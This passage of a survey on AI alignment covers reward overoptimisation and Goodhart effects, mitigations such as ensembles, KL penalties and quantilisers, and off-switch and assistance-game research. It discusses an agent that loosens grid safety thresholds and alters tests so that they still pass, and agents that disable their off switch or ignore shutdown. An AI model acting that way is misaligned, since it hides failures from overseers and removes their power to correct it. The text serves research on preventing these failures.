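At first the agent moves hours from rest to sightseeing, and she values the extra sightseeing more than the lost rest. After five hours, she loses more from each further hour than she gains. The surrogate keeps rising, but true utility falls without limit as rest approaches zero.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that optimising a surrogate separates it from the true utility under broad conditions. In the paper's model, the principal values L attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but a constraint limits how much of them can exist together. The surrogate depends on only some of them. If optimising the surrogate settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could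 reduce it further to increase an attribute that the surrogate includes.

The final state may still be better than the first one if the omitted attributes can't fall very far. The stronger theorem says when it must be worse. For any level of utility, however low, full optimisation eventually takes the principal below it if two conditions hold:

- Some omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The feasible states that are at least that good form a bounded set, so that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse.

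Diminishing returns are one way to meet the second condition. For example, the condition holds if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each extra unit of an attribute requires at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute increases. The result then holds for any method of optimisation and any choice of attributes in the surrogate. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a service that recommends content affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Optimising any surrogate that includes only two of these four eventually makes overall utility negative.

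Omitting rest from the surrogate does harm only if sightseeing and rest draw on a shared resource and the agent can give up a lot of rest for more sightseeing. With the same surrogate, an assistant that can only choose among five guided tours with fixed breaks is safer than one that plans every minute.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a surrogate needs to be safe for a very capable agent to optimise. They compare two baselines. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and does little good or harm. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, which would probably be disastrous. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance of these two robots.

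Under certain conditions, a surrogate that avoids catastrophe must contain a prohibitive number of bits about the true utility function. Each comparison query supplies at most one bit, so at least that many comparisons are needed. For example, an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid might be rewarded for few outages and passed simulation tests. It could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can rule out this failure after noticing it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

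The theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and has a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. As with the traveller's hours of rest, optimisation helps up to a point and then does harm.

### A low average error is not enough

Engineers usually test a surrogate by its average error on data like its training data. Suppose a surrogate is exactly right about every plan in the traveller's booking history except those with an overnight bus, which it overrates by 50 points. If one plan in 1,000 includes an overnight bus, the average error is only 0.05 points. But whenever a bus plan's surrogate score is 10 points above that of the best alternative, the agent chooses the bus plan and the traveller loses 40 points.

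A low average error does limit the regret. Let e be the average size of the error and p the probability of the rarest plan in the data. No plan's error can exceed e/p, because a larger error would by itself raise the average above e. The best plan's score is therefore at most e/p too low, and the chosen plan's score at most e/p too high, so the regret is at most 2e/p. With 1,048,576 equally common plans and an average error of 0.01 points, this bound is about 21,000 points, which guarantees nothing on a 100-point scale. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved for reinforcement learning that a sufficiently low average error ensures low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still permit a policy with high regret.

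The agent's search leads it to plans where the data are thin. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and a language model trained on its scores then writes answers far longer than any in the data. They had seen this in other experiments. They classify it as an "extremal" Goodhart effect, applying an existing classification to reward models.

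| Goodhart effect | How it arises | Travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Scores contain random error | The top hotel owes its place partly to luck |
| Extremal | The score tracks utility only within the usual range | Longer holidays were better up to two weeks, so the agent books three months |
| Causal | A feature accompanies good plans but doesn't make them good | Her best trips were long ones from a distant airport, so the agent sends her there for a weekend |
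| Adversarial | The agent manipulates the surrogate | The agent words a plan's description so as to raise its score |

### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as a language model is optimised against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the principal. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against these surrogates and scored their responses with the gold model.

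They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the surrogate picks one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method, the reward model and its data. In both formulas, true reward rises and then falls. Under best-of-n sampling, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at 2.7 times that distance.

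For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, true reward peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion responses. Best-of-n sampling is therefore mild optimisation. It reaches a given true reward at a much smaller KL divergence than reinforcement learning does, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two.

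Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

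Regressional effects alone can't explain these curves, since true reward would keep rising if the errors were independent and normal. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. Kwa and colleagues, having found light tails in open reward models, likewise suggest that the errors depend on true utility. Both explanations imply that the responses with the largest errors are also bad, and neither group established why.

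The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 to judge the results. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

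In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias examined the effect of training data in a larger experiment. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained surrogates with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then tested best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses each, and found the n at which the gold score peaked for each surrogate.

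Their theory treats the choice of a response as a selection problem much like the one with 1,000 options. If true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason for the second limit is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The agent knows nothing about the others, so the most it can do is pick the best relevant response among those 2M. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow only in proportion to ln(pM). A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

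In the experiment, the peak gold score did grow roughly as the square root of ln M. For the smallest surrogate, a square-root fit explained 99.2% of the variation and a fit proportional to ln M explained 99.0%, so the two are hard to tell apart. For the larger surrogates, the square root was more clearly the better fit. The pattern also held, slightly less closely, when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels.

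This growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) from 2.53 to 3.55, and raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is therefore an inefficient way to make harder optimisation safe.

These experiments use an AI model to stand in for the principal or to judge the results, so they measure how far a surrogate departs from that model, but not how far the model's judgements differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. They also didn't expect their language models to be capable of adversarial effects, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

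### Should an agent try to maximise an evaluation?

In 2022, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against building agents whose goal is a high score from an evaluator, or "grader". The grader might be a person, a reward model or a part of the agent itself. Turner worried that such an agent has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates, and that a capable agent will find them.

Turner compared two agents meant to make diamonds. The first wants diamonds and uses a grader to check its plans. The second wants the grader to output a high number. He expected training to give the second agent detailed knowledge of the grader, so that it would readily think of plans such as studying the grader's code. The first agent would have learned to think of plans about diamonds. It might still adopt a bad plan that happened to get a high grade, but it wouldn't look for one. He thought approval-directed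 agents were like the second agent and people were like the first, since people want to be happy and don't usually look for ways to trick their own judgement of what will make them happy.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether the two agents differ so much. Both choose plans using a model that predicts and evaluates consequences, and both depend on that model to detect plans that would deceive it. A grader that could reflect on plans might give a low score to any that involved tricking or replacing it. Whether the second agent is dangerous would then depend on how well the grader detects such plans.

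Shah also asked how anyone would train the first agent. Trying to teach a child to value hard work might produce one who values difficulty itself, enrols in ever harder courses and gets ever worse grades. A mistake in the agent's values could be as harmful as a mistake in the grader.

Shah and Turner disagreed partly about how thoroughly an agent searches. Shah argued that Turner's first agent, which keeps changing its plan to get a better grade, was itself optimising the grader's output. Turner compared the agent's search to gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce a measure of error. He argued that this is very different from picking at random among the networks with the lowest possible error. Shah thought random picking was a decent first approximation. Turner answered that gradient descent doesn't reliably find the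 minimum. A small network can reach a lower error by learning from a larger network than by learning from the data directly, so direct training doesn't always find the lowest error the small network can reach. Shah accepted many of these details but didn't see how they made one kind of agent safer. Both considered either approach hard, but Turner thought making a grader-maximiser safe was much harder, while Shah saw less difference.

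The hotel example supports Turner on one point. The agent's choice got worse as it considered more unfamiliar hotels, even though its surrogate and its rule for choosing stayed the same, so where an agent's candidate plans come from can matter as much as how it scores them. But this favours the agent that wants diamonds only if its training leads it to propose fewer overrated plans, and Shah's question about how to train it applies here too.

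## Keeping the surrogate tied to the principal

An agent can protect its principal from the surrogate's errors by asking her more questions, by giving doubtful options lower scores, or by limiting how far its choices depart from familiar ones. Asking more questions burdens the principal, and the other two methods can make the agent miss good options. None of these methods explains why a capable agent would keep accepting correction. Researchers have studied that problem mainly through a small model called the off-switch game.

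### Asking about the current favourite

The most direct safeguard is to ask the principal about whichever option the surrogate now ranks highest. The agent replaces that option's score with her answer, refits the surrogate, and repeats this until the top option is one she has already scored. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" takes a similar approach to teaching a simulated robot to do backflips, with people repeatedly comparing clips of its latest behaviour.

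Suppose again that the traveller's usual hotel is worth 8 to her, while 100 unfamiliar hotels are worth 2 each but have scores with a standard deviation of 3. An agent that simply books the top-scoring hotel gets 2.6 on average. About 2.3 of the unfamiliar hotels score above 8, so an agent that checks those hotels first needs 2.3 value queries on average to find that they are all overrated and book the usual one. With 1,000 unfamiliar hotels, it needs 23. It doesn't need to query the hotels that score below 8, because it would never have booked them.

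New queries correct overestimates at the top of the ranking, but they can miss a better option further down. The additive surrogate for the hire car and the airport transfer gave 47.5 points to the plan with both and 45.5 to the plan with only the car. If the agent asks about the plan with both and hears 46, it stops because no other plan scores higher, even though the plan with only the car is worth 47. The method also fails if the principal can't judge the top-ranked options, or if the agent has influenced her answers.

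### Pessimistic scores

When questions are expensive, the agent can instead mark down the options it is unsure about. A common way to measure this uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is a set of several reward models, and see where they disagree. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two rules for combining the scores r₁, …, r_k of an option x:

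worst case: r(x) = min{r₁(x), …, r_k(x)},

uncertainty-weighted: r(x) = average of the scores − λ × their variance.

The worst-case rule prevents an overestimate as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the option. Suppose five models score the unfamiliar hotels with independent errors. A hotel worth 2 can beat the usual one only if all five models score it above 8. The probability of that is about 6 in a billion, compared with 2.3% for a single model.

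Assuming that the models' errors are independent is optimistic. If all five models were trained on ratings inflated by flattering photographs, they will all repeat the mistake, and their agreement will make the score look reliable.

Pessimism also makes the traveller miss good hotels. The lowest of five scores averages 3.5 points below the true value, so an unfamiliar hotel worth 10 would score about 6.5. It would beat the usual hotel only 23% of the time, compared with 75% under a single model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much pessimism excludes good policies in this way. Its method trains a single reward model to give low scores to the responses that a policy selects for their high scores, while still predicting the human comparisons as accurately as possible.

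*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing each score with a probability distribution and then calculating one effective score from it. One approach is to assume that the true distribution may be worse than the estimated one, with a price on each alternative that is proportional to its KL divergence from the estimate. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this gives an effective score of

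μ − ησ²/2,

where η sets the degree of caution. This is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = η/2, so the rule has a justification beyond convenience, at least when the errors are roughly normal.

### Penalties for unfamiliar behaviour

The KL penalty used in RLHF discourages whatever the reference policy rarely does, and it needs no estimate of uncertainty. Suppose the reference policy books an overnight bus on one trip in 1,000, and the surrogate scores the bus plan 10 points above the alternative. The best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the bus by e^(10/β).

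| β | Chance of booking the bus | Average loss if the bus is really 40 points worse | Average gain if it is really 10 points better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 38 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 13% | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3 | 0.07 |

A strong penalty eliminates nearly all the loss from an overrated bus, but also nearly all the gain from one whose score is accurate. The agent has to set β without knowing whether the bus is overrated.

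Aouad and colleagues conclude that divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. By that rule, if every response is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles the divergence that the data can support.

The penalty is not enough on its own, as the overoptimisation of DPO and the theorem on heavy-tailed errors showed. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) therefore combines the penalty with an ensemble. It takes the lowest of the rewards implied by several trained policies, r⁻, and looks for the policy that maximises

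E[r⁻(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The ensemble catches errors that its members don't share, and the penalty limits shared errors if the overrated responses are rare under the reference policy.

### Quantilisers

A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution P. For example, the agent could draw 1,000 plans from the records of human travel agents, rank them with its surrogate, and book one of the top 100 at random, which makes q = 0.1. The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives each option above the threshold a probability of P(x)/q, gives options below it zero, and shares what remains among ties in proportion to P. No option can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

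Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q.

Let c(x) be the harm that option x would do, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding up over all options gives a bound on the expected harm:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c]/q.

This holds however wrong the surrogate is, even if the agent doesn't know which options are harmful. Suppose one trusted plan in 1,000 includes an overnight bus that loses the traveller 40 points, so a random trusted plan has an expected loss of 0.04. If the surrogate's scores are roughly normal, q has the following effects.

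| q | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Highest possible expected loss from buses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 40 |

The bound is useless in the last row, because every plan in the top fraction could include a bus. In the other rows, the agent scores far below the best of a million plans, which would score 4.9.

A quantiliser protects against rare disasters better than a KL penalty does. The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a few very unlikely options become vastly more likely. A quantiliser limits how much more likely each option can become.

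*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one. A random pick is very likely safe, but a search for the most extreme apple might find only bad ones. The text also discusses where a trusted distribution should come from. Records of human choices are one source, but are of little use for tasks that people have never done. Long tasks weaken the bound further. Suppose a disaster takes three separate steps, each with probability 1 in 1,000 under P. Their joint probability is one in a billion, but an agent that quantilises each step with q = 0.01 could raise it to 1 in 1,000.

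*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilisers to lose too much performance to be worth using, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and not just the dangerous part. This seems right for agents that do ordinary work in a competitive market, but less persuasive for rare decisions with very high stakes, where a mediocre but safe choice may be good enough.

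### The off-switch game

Designers impose all these limits on the agent. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent could have its own reason to let someone overrule it. In their model, the agent is considering a single action. It can take the action immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the principal to either allow it or switch the agent off. The game is a small example of an assistance game, in which the agent and the principal share an objective that only the principal knows.

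Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +1 to the principal with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, it expects

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

If it waits and she makes no mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so it expects

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Waiting is better by 0.4, even though the agent already thought the action was probably good. The principal's veto has a positive value of information, like an answer to a question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the principal is rational and vetoing loses no utility, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

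The gain shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. If the action is good with probability p, acting at once is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p. For p above one half, the gain is therefore 1 − p, which is only 0.01 at p = 0.99 and zero at p = 1. If the principal also gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, no errors | Wait, 10% errors | Wait, 40% errors |
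|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An agent that thinks the action is probably good should wait only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the principal is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. Sometimes the agent shouldn't wait. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

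They also derive a general formula for the case where the agent's belief about the action's utility U is normal with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C),

where π(U) is the probability that the principal allows an action of utility U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrides the agent's best guess. The last term is what the agent would lose if her vetoes were random, like lightning strikes. The term before it is larger when the agent is more uncertain and when her decisions depend more on U. As σ falls to zero this term disappears, and the agent has nothing left to gain from waiting.

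In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extended the game to an agent that first learns from comparisons. They simulated 1,000 principals, each of whom gave 30 noisy answers. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network does, never waited for approval. Three agents that also tracked their uncertainty, each using a different approximation, sometimes waited and made similar decisions. They also show that if consulting the principal carries any penalty, an agent without uncertainty never consults her, even when she is perfectly rational.

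### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the principal knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

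| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user with version 1.0 should say no, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 should say yes, which is worth 2 on average, so the overall average is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to 7/4. The assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational user, for her own benefit.

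If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the result would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the principal more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best agent defer less often. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differences in belief also undermine their own guarantees.

### Fully updated deference

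Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out a gap in their own argument. In their game, the agent can learn about the principal's preferences only from her veto. With another source, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants from that source, and decide for itself. Suppose it could read her emails and judge correctly 95% of the time whether the action is good. In the example with p = 0.6, acting on that judgment would be worth 0.55, while waiting for a principal who errs 10% of the time is worth 0.5.

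*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses a more general version of this objection. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, raised it in response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Stuart Russell and his colleagues develop assistance games. According to the objection, the agent defers only because the principal knows something about the objective that it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from her veto and has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may already have a reason to avoid being switched off, so that it can finish learning and then act. Uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because the agent averages over it and behaves as if it had a single fixed utility function.

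This would be harmless if the agent ended up with the right utility function, but a misspecified model can leave it confident and wrong. In the post's illustration, an AI is sure it should fill the universe with paperclips and unsure only which colour people like best. It has a reason to ask about colours but no reason to listen to anyone who objects to paperclips.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early name for assistance games.) A safe action is worth 1 to the principal, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. Only the principal knows which. In one case out of ten, the agent's reward function has a sign error that turns the possible values of the risky action into 2 and 54. An agent with this error prefers the risky action whatever she says. It also ignores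 an instruction to shut down, because it assigns a value of 0 to shutting down and at least 2 to continuing.

In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and the risky action is actually worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the principal can expect a loss from using the agent, however well she plays. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown instructions, she can recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it does something else. This is worth 0.9 on average. But if a faulty agent can find a route on which she cannot shut it down, she can again expect a loss.

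Carey also tested a simple version of the indifference scheme, which compensates the agent for what it loses by shutting down. It worked when avoiding the switch left the agent slightly worse off, and failed when avoiding it left the agent slightly better off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises earlier findings on resistance to shutdown. It states an impossibility result for agents that simply maximise expected reward under their beliefs. The result covers a setting where the agents can tamper with the reward and the reward function mistakenly gives catastrophic states a positive value.

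### Replies to the objection

Defenders of assistance games can answer that the loss of deference is not a separate problem, because an agent that has correctly learned what the principal wants will shut down whenever that is better for her. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent obeys in this sense if it knows her values from its observations, if it controls whether the shutdown happens, and if she never requests an unnecessary shutdown. It adds that such agents often fail outside these restricted conditions. The objection then reduces to misspecification, which affects every method of learning preferences.

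This is fair, but it gives up much of the reason for having an off switch. As Carey argues, people need the switch most when every other safeguard has failed, and a wrong model of their preferences is one such case. A weaker version of the reply seems more defensible. An agent that still has a lot to learn has a reason to defer, so uncertainty is useful even if it is temporary.

Designers could also deliberately keep the agent uncertain. Suppose the agent's evidence gives an action a 0.99 probability of being good, but its designers make it act as if the probability were 0.6. Asking for approval reduces utility by 0.05. If the evidence is right, asking yields 0.94 and acting at once yields 0.98, so the caution loses 0.04 per decision. If the agent's model is wrong and the probability really is 0.6, asking yields 0.55 instead of 0.2, a gain of 0.35. With these numbers, the caution is worthwhile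 if the model is wrong in this way in more than about one decision in ten.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured this loss in simulations. The agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Extra uncertainty protects the principal only if it covers the actual mistake, so making the AI in the paperclip example less sure about colours would not help.

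### Preferences that don't rank everything

Benavoli and colleagues think part of the trouble comes from how people collect preference data. Annotators usually have to pick one of two responses, even if they find them incomparable. Suppose a traveller cares about comfort and the climate. A flight beats the train by 4 points on comfort and loses by 3 points on climate. If she has to choose, she compares weighted averages of the two scores, but the weight on comfort varies each time, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks the flight whenever that weight is above 3/7, which is about 76% of the time.

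An agent that assumes a single utility function will treat the other 24% of her choices as errors. If it is also certain about her utility function, it will conclude that waiting for her decision only introduces mistakes. Yet she is rational in the relevant sense, because she always picks an option that is better on both counts.

The proposed remedy is to let the principal say that she can't choose, and to learn a separate utility function for each consideration. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational principal is then never dominated, even if the agent is certain, meaning that no alternative is better on every count. This partly answers the problem of fully updated deference, because it removes one reason an agent might overrule the principal when it is certain. But it doesn't give the agent a positive reason to consult her, and an agent that is certain still shouldn't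 defer to a principal who makes real errors.

Their treatment of shutdown answers the objection more directly. They first consider giving the agent a bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction. The bonus must exceed everything the agent could gain by finishing its tasks, so no finite bonus is large enough for every possible number of tasks. They therefore use a lexicographic utility function, which ranks options by obedience first and uses the tasks only to break ties. An agent with this function obeys shutdown instructions no matter how certain it is about the tasks.

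Strict priority works best for clear instructions. If a rule such as "do not kill" had strict priority, it could forbid all driving, because every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such a system. They also don't analyse behaviour over time, when an agent might act early to influence whether anyone ever gives the instruction.

### Tests of assistance games

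Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in tiny examples with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Both gain a point when either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake.

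PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, produced assistants that did almost nothing. An assistant that doesn't know the plan makes many mistakes at first, so early in training it mainly learned that building loses points. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success when they separated prediction from choice. A neural network predicted the finished house and the person's next moves, and a search procedure used these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. The predicted house is an explicit surrogate that the assistant updates with everything the person does.

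They compared this assistant with one that had learned to imitate an expert human helper. The builder in these tests was a model of human players.

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitates an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26% |

Real players then built the same house with different helpers and rated them on a five-point scale. The assistant from the assistance game scored 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to correction. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often worked out the mistake and removed the others.

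These results show that an agent can stay uncertain about a very large set of goals and still be useful. They are weaker evidence about the objection of fully updated deference. The network assigned a probability to every type of block in every position, so the true plan was always among its hypotheses. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test whether the assistant would let a player switch it off. They also did not compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply to this game. They suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the moves and a description of the user's task as the hidden goal.

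An agent can resist correction even when the true goal is among its hypotheses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who are building one of two shapes. The person places the next block and the robot places the last one. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that she places her block as she would if she were working alone. If she wants A, she has to put it at the side; if she wants B, she is equally likely to choose either position. After seeing a block at the side, a robot that gave A a prior probability of b now gives it

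2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.3, this is only 0.46. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes B. If she had put her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted B and would have completed B with a block at the side. If she wants A, a robot that starts out more than two thirds sure of B will therefore build B whatever she does. A robot that wrongly favours A doesn't have this problem, because a block on top makes it certain that she wants B.

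Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. A person who wants B and knows how the robot reasons would put her block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. The robot then builds the right shape whatever it believed at first, and signalling doesn't delay the task. They prove that this works whenever every goal has a distinct signal that causes no delay. They checked the method with calculations, without human participants. The method fails if a person who wants B puts her block at the side without thinking about the robot. The robot would take this as a request for A, whereas the one that started out 70% sure of B would have built B.
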